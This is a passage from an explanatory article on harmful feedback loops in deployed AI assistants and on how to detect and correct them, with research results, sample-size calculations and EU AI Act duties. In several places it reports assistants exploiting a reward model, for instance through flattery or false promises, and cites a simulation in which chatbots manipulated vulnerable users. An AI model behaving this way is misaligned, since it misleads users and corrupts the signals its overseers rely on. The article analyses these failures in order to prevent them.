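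The rest of the evidence is mixed. Over the whole year, diversity on these topics fell among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users, and other measures of diversity gave unclear results for one of the three switches. In a separate analysis of the most active 1% of users that controlled for the user and the time of writing, all six measures fell after updates, but only two of the declines were statistically significant.

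Qiu and colleagues test for cause with a regression kink design, which assumes that other influences change smoothly, so a sudden bend in the trend on the day of a switch must come from the switch. This accounts for slow changes, such as a growing audience, but not for other events around the same date, and with only three dates a single coincidence matters a lot. The researchers say they aren't certain why the drops occurred.

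Even a perfect estimate would show only that the new version changed what people wrote about. The hypothesis also requires that this happened because the new version had learned from users. New versions also differ in skill, tone and what they refuse to discuss. If one declined more political questions, users might stop asking them, and diversity would fall without anyone's beliefs changing.

To separate these explanations, the developer could train two versions that differ only in whether they learned from recent users, then randomly assign people to them for several months. Meta ran a similar comparison between copies trained on recent and older conversations, but it measured engagement. Outside researchers could use a browser extension that alters a chatbot's answers, as Qiu and colleagues suggest.

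### Evaluators drift too

When the grading standard changes, scores change even if the assistant doesn't. Suppose the shop's guidelines start to count an answer as wrong if it leaves out the $5 return fee, and this is the only fault in 6% of all answers. The pass rate falls from 90% to 84%, and a reward model trained on labels from both periods learns a blend of the two standards. Rewording an automated judge's prompt can have the same effect. *Who Drifted* (2026) simulates such a change by telling the same judge to give the top score only to flawless work and to choose the lower score when in doubt.

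People's judgments also vary when the guidelines stay the same. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) examined a dataset in which each person labelled 200 small images. Average accuracy was 94.9%, but 18 people's accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points between the first and second half of their session. Preferences are even less consistent. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated their comparisons of chatbot answers after three days and preferred the same answer in only 68% of cases. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) found an annotator who had rated the same answer 87 one time and 54 another. It classified only one of 44 such inconsistencies as a genuine change of preference.

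Random variation like this mostly averages out over many labels, but a shift in one direction doesn't. Glickman and Sharot's results suggest that evaluators who read one model's answers all day could come to share its standards. They could also tire of its style. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), two annotators marked annoying rhetorical contrasts in research papers. One marked 5.6% of recent examples in the first batch and 10.0% in a batch labelled on a different day. But among 80 hidden repeats, that annotator changed only two labels to "annoying" and none the other way, which is too few to show whether the annotator's standard had changed.

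Replacing an automated judge can be more disruptive. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) scored the same proposals with Mistral-Small 3.1 and its successor, 3.2. The new version gave 93% of the proposals the same score as one another, and 59% of the top 30% changed. Two random selections of 30% would differ by 70% on average, so the two judges' selections overlapped only a little more than chance. If a new judge is harsher by half a point, adding half a point to its scores corrects the difference, but no adjustment can recover differences between proposals that the scores no longer show. Newer or larger judges are also not reliably better. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) compared successive sizes of Qwen3 and successive releases of MiniMax, and found that only the step from the smallest Qwen3 model to the next clearly helped.

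### Alignment collapse

A reward model goes out of date as the assistant changes, so developers retrain it on judgements of the assistant's latest answers. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, show how this repair can fail:

1. The reward model overrates some kind of answer, such as a charming false promise.
2. Training makes the assistant produce more of those answers.
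3. The developer collects judgements of the new answers and retrains the reward model on them.
4. The new data come mostly from the region that the assistant has been exploiting. A reward model too simple to represent real quality can't fit them without going wrong somewhere, and its remaining errors steer the next round.

They trace the failure to something that standard training leaves out. It treats the reward model as fixed, although today's answers become tomorrow's training data for it. A full calculation gives each answer an effective reward:

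effective reward = current score + effect of this answer on future scores

If the reward model overrates an answer, honest judgements of that answer will pull its score down later. An assistant trained on the effective reward would therefore avoid it now. The proposed remedy, foresighted policy optimisation, adds an approximation of the missing term. In its simplest form, this is

correction = −(score − true quality) × (how easily training changes the score).

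Since developers don't know an answer's true quality, a practical version uses the change in its score after the last retraining. Suppose a false promise scored 0.9 before retraining and 0.7 after, while an honest answer scored 0.6 both times. Standard training still rewards the false promise more. Adding the change in score, −0.2, lowers the false promise to 0.5, below the honest answer's 0.6.

In a small simulation with a known best answer, standard training approached that answer and then drifted away, while the corrected version, which had access to the true quality, reached it. Collapse was most likely when the reward model was too small. Enlarging the reward model helped standard training considerably and may be the easier remedy.

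The researchers then trained Llama 3.2 1B, a very small language model, for 500 rounds. A frozen copy of the model supplied the "human" preferences, and an automated judge compared the results with those of standard training on 817 questions designed to test truthfulness:

| Correction | Wins | Losses | Ties | Win rate without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the true preferences | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.2% |
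| Estimated from score changes | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.6% |

Only the second version would be available to a real developer, and its advantage is slight. It won 52.5% of comparisons, counting ties as half. Its p-value of 0.029 comes from a test for improvement only, and a test for a difference in either direction would give about 0.057. The comparisons also don't show whether standard training had made the language model worse.

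The remedy depends on honest judgements in step 3. Gauthier and colleagues note that the missing term gives a bonus to answers that push the reward model to overrate them. If customers reward flattery, looking ahead could favour answers that lead the reward model to score flattery higher, just as the "optimal" notice pushed customers to accept exchanges.

### Telling harmful drift from a real change in what people want

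Some changes in users have nothing to do with the model. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) gives the example of a hospital whose patient population is aging. Changes caused by the model can be good, as when a model predicts that a patient will return to the hospital, and the hospital arranges follow-up care that keeps her well. The shop therefore needs to know both what caused a change and whether customers are better off.

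Suppose approval of chatty answers rises from 55% to 65% in a year, during which the assistant became much chattier. Customers may have got used to the style, their tastes may have changed for other reasons, or the chatty answers may have improved. Different data bear on each possibility:

| Data | What they would reveal |
|---|---|
| Ratings from random customers who got an even mix of styles all year | Whether approval rose without the extra exposure |
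| New customers' ratings of last year's stored answers | Whether tastes changed or the answers did |
| Old and new evaluators' grades for those stored answers | Whether the grading standard moved |
| Later complaints, repeat questions and failed returns | Whether the answers helped |

The first comparison gives the best evidence about cause, although customers in both groups may come to like chatty answers from using other companies' chatbots.

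When a question has a true answer, researchers can also separate a model's influence on people from people learning the truth. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, studied 179 questions on the forecasting site Metaculus that were open before and after ChatGPT's launch. The community's forecasts moved towards both the language models' predictions and the actual outcomes. After Spiro accounted for the movement towards the outcomes, the remaining movement towards the models' predictions was too small to distinguish from zero.

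This is only weak reassurance. The study had about a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated, and the predictions came from models such as GPT-4o, which didn't exist when forecasters made the updates in early 2023. The method is still useful. If a shop finds that more and more customers believe they can return opened headphones, but its policy hasn't changed, the assistant may be misleading them.

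A preference for chatty answers has no such fact to check it against. The shop can let some customers try each style for a month and then choose between them. If they still prefer the chatty style, the shop has a good reason to provide it, even if the assistant caused that preference.

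## Detecting and correcting a harmful feedback loop

The shop can find out how a year of chatty answers affected its customers only if some customers got a different mix throughout that year. Most safeguards against feedback loops likewise produce data that nobody can reconstruct afterwards, so the shop has to pay for them before it sees any problem.

### Keeping some data outside the loop

In a random 2% of conversations, or 200 a day, the shop can have the software choose the tone and the offer at random instead of by predicted rating. The software chooses only among acceptable options, such as an exchange or a refund when the policy allows both. It logs the probability of each choice for later use in inverse-probability weighting. If customers approve of 55% of the optimised answers and 50% of the random ones, random selection leaves ten fewer customers satisfied each day. The ratings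 from these conversations show how customers respond to offers that the optimised assistant has stopped making, but not to offers left out of the random selection.

Customers in the lottery may also bring habits from earlier conversations with the optimised assistant. Measuring slow effects takes a long-term holdout. Suppose 5% of customers stay on an old version for months, and the new one satisfies 81% of customers instead of 80%. The holdout then means five fewer satisfied customers a day, and the operator has to run two systems. The old version still needs current policy pages, or the comparison will mostly measure the effect of outdated pages. A holdout can't reveal a fault that both versions share. It also works better for a product that people use daily than for a shop whose customers write twice a year.

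To track correctness, the shop can have specialists check two gold sets, one with the assistant's answers to 400 fixed questions and one with a fresh random sample of 400 answers from each week's traffic.

| Fixed set | Fresh set | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Falls | Falls | The assistant got worse |
| Steady | Falls | Customers are asking new or harder questions |
| Rises | Steady | The fixed questions have leaked into training, or developers have tuned the assistant to them |
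| Falls | Steady | The stored reference answers are out of date, or the assistant has lost a skill that customers rarely need |

Neither set reveals a change in the specialists' own standard unless the shop slips some old answers back in for regrading.

Including original human data, such as answers written by refund specialists, in every training round can stabilise the mix of outputs, but it holds back good changes as well as bad ones. The half-original training set that held the chatty style at 55% would also have held correct answers at 55%.

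It may not be enough either. In *Large Language Models Suffer From Their Own Output*, Briesch, Sobania and Rothlauf (2023) repeatedly trained a language model on its own output, using logic expressions so that a program could verify every result. The outputs stayed correct but became less varied, and fresh data slowed this decline without stopping it. A team that monitored only correctness would have missed the problem. Counting how often each style and each offer appears takes very little work, so the shop should do that too.

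Detecting and correcting a harmful feedback loop depends on logs that link each example to the version of the system that produced it, including the prompt, policy pages and automated judge in use at the time. *What Article 15 actually asks for*, from the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded, says that a test report without a version name "is not evidence". Detailed logs take up storage and create privacy duties. They also don't show when text came from an outside AI system, such as when a customer pastes in a complaint written by another chatbot or an evaluator secretly asks a chatbot for the verdict.

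### How many answers to check

Suppose the share of correct answers falls from 80% to 78%. Whether the shop notices depends on how many answers its specialists check. For a test with a 5% false-alarm rate and 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of this size, a common approximation is

answers per version = 16 × *p*(1 − *p*) / *d*²,

where *p* is the starting share and *d* is the change. Here that gives 16 × 0.8 × 0.2 / 0.02² = 6,400. (A more exact formula gives about 6,500.) The number grows with the square of the precision, so detecting a one-point fall takes four times as many.

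Two versions need 12,800 checked answers, 6,400 each. One specialist checking 100 a day would need 128 working days. A new version with 10% of the shop's traffic produces only 7,000 answers a week, so nearly all of a week's answers would need checking. The fresh gold set, at 400 answers a week, would take 16 weeks to reach 6,400. An automated judge with corrected scores reduces the work, but only modestly if it makes as many errors as the one in the earlier example.

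Testing both versions on the same stored questions requires far fewer checked answers, because most questions are equally easy or hard for both. If only the old version is right on 4% of questions and only the new one is right on 2%, about 1,200 questions, or 2,400 checked answers, are enough to detect the difference. The shop should usually run this test before a live one. But a test on stored questions can't measure how the new version changes what customers ask next.

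Rare harms need far larger samples. It takes about 23,500 checked answers per version to detect a rise from one harmful answer in 1,000 to two. Even if specialists check 6,400 answers and find none that reveals another customer's address, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 2,100, by the usual 95% limit. That would be nearly five leaks a day at the shop. For rare harms, an automated screen that reads every answer and passes suspicious ones to people is therefore better than relying on random checks. A random sample of the remaining answers is still needed to estimate what the screen misses.

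An average can also hide a problem that affects a small group. If 2% of customers are vulnerable and correctness for them falls by 20 points, the overall figure falls by only 0.4 points. A random sample of 6,400 answers would include about 128 of theirs, enough to detect only a fall of about 15 points or more. The shop can instead deliberately check more of that group's answers. Checking about 290 per version would be enough to detect a ten-point fall. With 10% of traffic, the new version gives this group 20 answers a day, so collecting enough would take about two weeks.

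Splitting the results too finely creates false alarms. With 20 independent groups and a 5% false-alarm rate for each, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%, so the shop should check a bad result in one group with a second sample before rolling back. The split also misses any group the shop hasn't thought to record. In the simulation of manipulative chatbots, the model identified vulnerable users by their favourite colour.

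### Did the model cause the change?

A holdout, a group of customers kept on the old assistant, gives the simplest estimate of how much the new assistant changes what customers ask for. Suppose 20% of customers ask for an exchange in January. By June the share is 32% among customers with the new assistant and 26% in the holdout. About six points of the 12-point rise would have happened without the new assistant, which accounts for the other six. The old assistant also influences its users, so it could have caused part of the rise seen in both groups.

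Watching the error rate is a poor way to detect a harmful feedback loop, because the loop can make predictions look better. Fybish and Susnjak give the example of a model that predicts which patients will die. If doctors withdraw life-saving treatment from those patients, more of them die, and the model appears accurate.

Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future*, propose an experiment for data streams, where cases keep arriving and a program classifies each one. They call it CheckerBoard Performative Drift Detection. Suppose a bank suspects that approving a certain kind of loan attracts more applications of the same kind:

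1. The bank divides applications into bands by size. It approves every small loan and rejects every large one, whatever their merits.
2. After a fixed number of applications, say 1,000, it swaps the two rules, and it keeps swapping.
3. Within each period, it compares the first 100 applications with the last 100 to see which kinds became more common.
4. A statistical test checks whether these changes depend on the decisions.

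A recession might also raise demand for small loans, but it wouldn't reverse every time the bank swapped its rules.

The researchers tested the method on simulated streams of 100,000 cases, with 50 runs per setting. It handled most outside changes well, provided they came less often than the swaps. It detected strong loops more reliably than weak ones. In one set of tests, with loops that made the predicted kind of case rarer, the method raised an alarm in 4% of runs with the weakest loop, 50% with one ten times as strong, and 94% to 100% with the strongest. It also raised an alarm in 10% of runs with no loop. Across all the experiments, false alarms ranged from 0% to 20%. Gower-Winter and colleagues call this low, but they had set the test's threshold at 1%, so the method seems less reliable than its nominal error rate suggests.

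They also tested two standard drift detectors. ADWIN, which monitors the incoming data, detected all but the weakest loops when paired with a model that caused them, though it can't distinguish a loop from any other change. DDM, which monitors the error rate, detected none because the loops in these tests didn't raise it. The EU newsletter likewise advises monitoring inputs as well as accuracy, on the grounds that loops show up in the inputs first.

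Nobody had tried the checkerboard method in a real deployment when the paper appeared. The closest test used three real datasets with artificial loops added. The method worked almost perfectly on the water quality and loan data, except with the weakest loop, but failed on the credit card data, where only 0.172% of cases were fraudulent. So rare harms are a problem for this method, as they are when choosing sample sizes. The method also works poorly once a loop has settled, because the data then stop changing. A team would therefore have to run it soon after launch.

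The biggest obstacle is that the method deliberately misclassifies some cases. A bank can't ethically reject good applicants for the sake of an experiment, and the shop can't give customers false return rules. But the shop could alternate harmless choices, such as giving customers in the north chatty answers in odd months and formal ones in even months, with the reverse in the south. If approval of the chatty style follows the switches, the assistant is probably shaping tastes, whereas a rise everywhere at once probably has another cause. An effect that outlasts the month would blur the comparison, so the periods need to be long.

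Correctly identifying a harmful loop doesn't make it obvious how to fix it, because retraining the model changes the loop. In *Performative Drift Resistant Classification Using Generative Domain Adversarial Networks*, Makowski, Gower-Winter and Krempl (2025) simulated a credit model whose predictions shifted the applicants' data. They knew of no public dataset with a known loop of this kind, so they created one. After ten rounds, the data had moved about 18% further from its starting point when a newly retrained model caused each round's drift than when a fixed model did.

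Their alternative trains a network to undo the drift by translating new applications back into the form of the old ones. When a fixed model drove the drift, its accuracy fell from 71.5% to 63.2% over ten rounds without translation, and from 72.7% to 67.5% with it. A model retrained every round on correct labels stayed at 71.4%. Retraining was more accurate only because the simulation supplied correct labels for every case, including rejected applicants, for whom a bank has no such labels.

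### When the signals disagree

A new version may raise ratings but lower correctness, so before the shop sees the results, it should decide which measures can block a release. A measure should have this veto if it tracks a harm that higher ratings can't make up for, such as false refund promises, leaks of personal data or agreement with a customer's mistaken claims. The shop should also keep that measure out of the training reward. A small fall in ratings shouldn't block a release, because an honest "no" to a customer also lowers ratings.

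Every veto will sometimes block a harmless version. With ten independent vetoes and a 5% false-alarm rate for each, 40% of harmless versions would fail. If the shop repeats each failed test on a new sample and rejects the version only after a second failure, that share drops to about 2.5%. But a worse version that a single test would catch 80% of the time is then caught only 64% of the time. For leaks of customers' addresses, one confirmed case should be enough to reject the version.

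The wording of the rule also matters, because "no significant fall in correctness" is an easy test to pass with a small sample. With 400 checked answers per version, the margin of error on the difference is about 5.5 points, so a version could be five points worse and still pass. A safer rule requires the result to rule out a fall of more than two points. That takes about 6,300 answers per version if the versions are really equal. A team that can't check that many should say openly that it accepts a wider limit.

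Expert doubts should outweigh a good A/B test when they concern something that the test doesn't measure. For example, a test based on ratings can't rule out flattery, and OpenAI has promised to let such behavioural concerns block a launch. If the experts' concern is vague, the shop can show them 100 pairs of answers without revealing which version wrote each answer. If they mark the new version's answer as worse in more than about 60 pairs, the result is unlikely to be due to chance. They can then name the fault, and the team can write a test for it. This might delay the release by a week. If the experts only dislike a friendlier tone that customers enjoy, and correctness hasn't changed, the customers' view should count for more.

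Developers should remove a signal from the training reward if it keeps rising while checked correctness stalls or falls. Suppose three updates raise both thumbs-up ratings and correctness, and a fourth raises ratings by two points but lowers correctness by one. The extra approval then comes from something other than better answers. The shop can stop using thumbs-up ratings as a reward but keep monitoring them, since a sudden drop may reveal an outage or a confusing new page. Meta's team made a similar choice with its predictions of user behaviour.

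Reserving a signal for monitoring doesn't protect it completely. If developers try 20 versions and release the one with the best score, they are still optimising for that score. With 400 checked answers per version, the best of 20 identical versions would look almost four points better than it is, by chance. Developers need to retest the chosen version on answers they didn't use to select it.

### Repairing a model that has already drifted

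Remedies tested on language models have had mixed results. In Taori and Hashimoto's tests, much longer training largely stopped the growth in quotation marks but reduced accuracy. Quotation marks are also a much simpler target than, say, prejudice. In the simulation of manipulative chatbots, adding safety examples had little effect.

Correcting the faulty labels looks more promising. WildReward's smaller reward model handled refusals far better after about 0.3% of its labels were corrected. That result comes from a single round of training on a different task, so the contrast with the safety examples is suggestive at best. Still, a few labels that are all wrong in the same direction seem to do more harm than a large amount of good data can offset.

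Developers shouldn't rely on a model alone to find its own faults. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Pride and Prejudice*, had six language models repeatedly criticise and revise their own output. The text became more fluent, but the models' bias towards their own output grew. Accurate outside feedback reduced the bias, as did using larger models. The experiment involved no retraining, but a developer who lets a model choose its own training examples risks the same problem.

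To repair the system, the shop would first stop further training and restore the last good version. The team would then use the logs to find every example that came from the faulty versions, including examples already copied into later training sets. Specialists would relabel a sample to find out what went wrong, and the team would remove or correct the rest. Retraining should start from the good version, because the faulty behavior may persist in the other one even after the data are clean. The shop would lose anything useful that the faulty versions had learned.

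### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act sets rules for high-risk systems. These include many used in hiring, lending and education (Annex III) and AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices (Annex I). A shop's help assistant would probably not count as high-risk.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires developers of high-risk systems that continue to learn after sale to eliminate or reduce "as far as possible" the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. They must also address any such feedback loops with "appropriate mitigation measures". The article doesn't specify a numerical limit or a method. The newsletter suggests random exploration, labels from outside the loop, or a documented decision to stop the system from learning.

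The wording fits a hiring tool that learns only from the candidates it recommended, but it fits flattery less well, since a model can learn to flatter from ratings without any earlier biased output. It also doesn't settle whether a rapid series of fixed versions, like Cursor's, counts as a system that continues to learn. The wording is part of the Act's provisions on robustness, in which *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings.

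Article 72 of the AI Act (consolidated text, AI Act Service Desk) requires providers to collect and analyse data on a high-risk system's performance throughout its lifetime, so that they can check whether it still meets the Act's requirements. They must have a written plan for this monitoring. According to Recital 155, monitoring should help providers deal sooner with risks from systems that keep learning.

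The EU postponed many of these rules in July 2026 through the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026):

| Provision | Date |
|---|---|
| Article 15, for uses listed in Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| Article 15, for products covered by Annex I | 2 August 2028 |
| Article 72 | 2 August 2026 |
| Commission guidance and template for the monitoring plan | due by 2 September 2027 |

Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems becomes applicable* confirms the date for Article 72. But the article seems to have little practical effect yet, because the rules that classify a system as high-risk and the requirements that providers are supposed to monitor don't apply until later.

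Systems already on the market before the relevant date are exempt from the high-risk rules unless their design changes significantly afterwards, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. It is hard to say when many small updates add up to a significant change. The July regulation also widened an exception that lets companies process sensitive personal data, such as health or ethnicity, when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The wider exception could make it easier to split results by group.

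Companies also lack technical standards for meeting these duties. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They had since published one harmonised standard, on quality management, and were still developing the rest.
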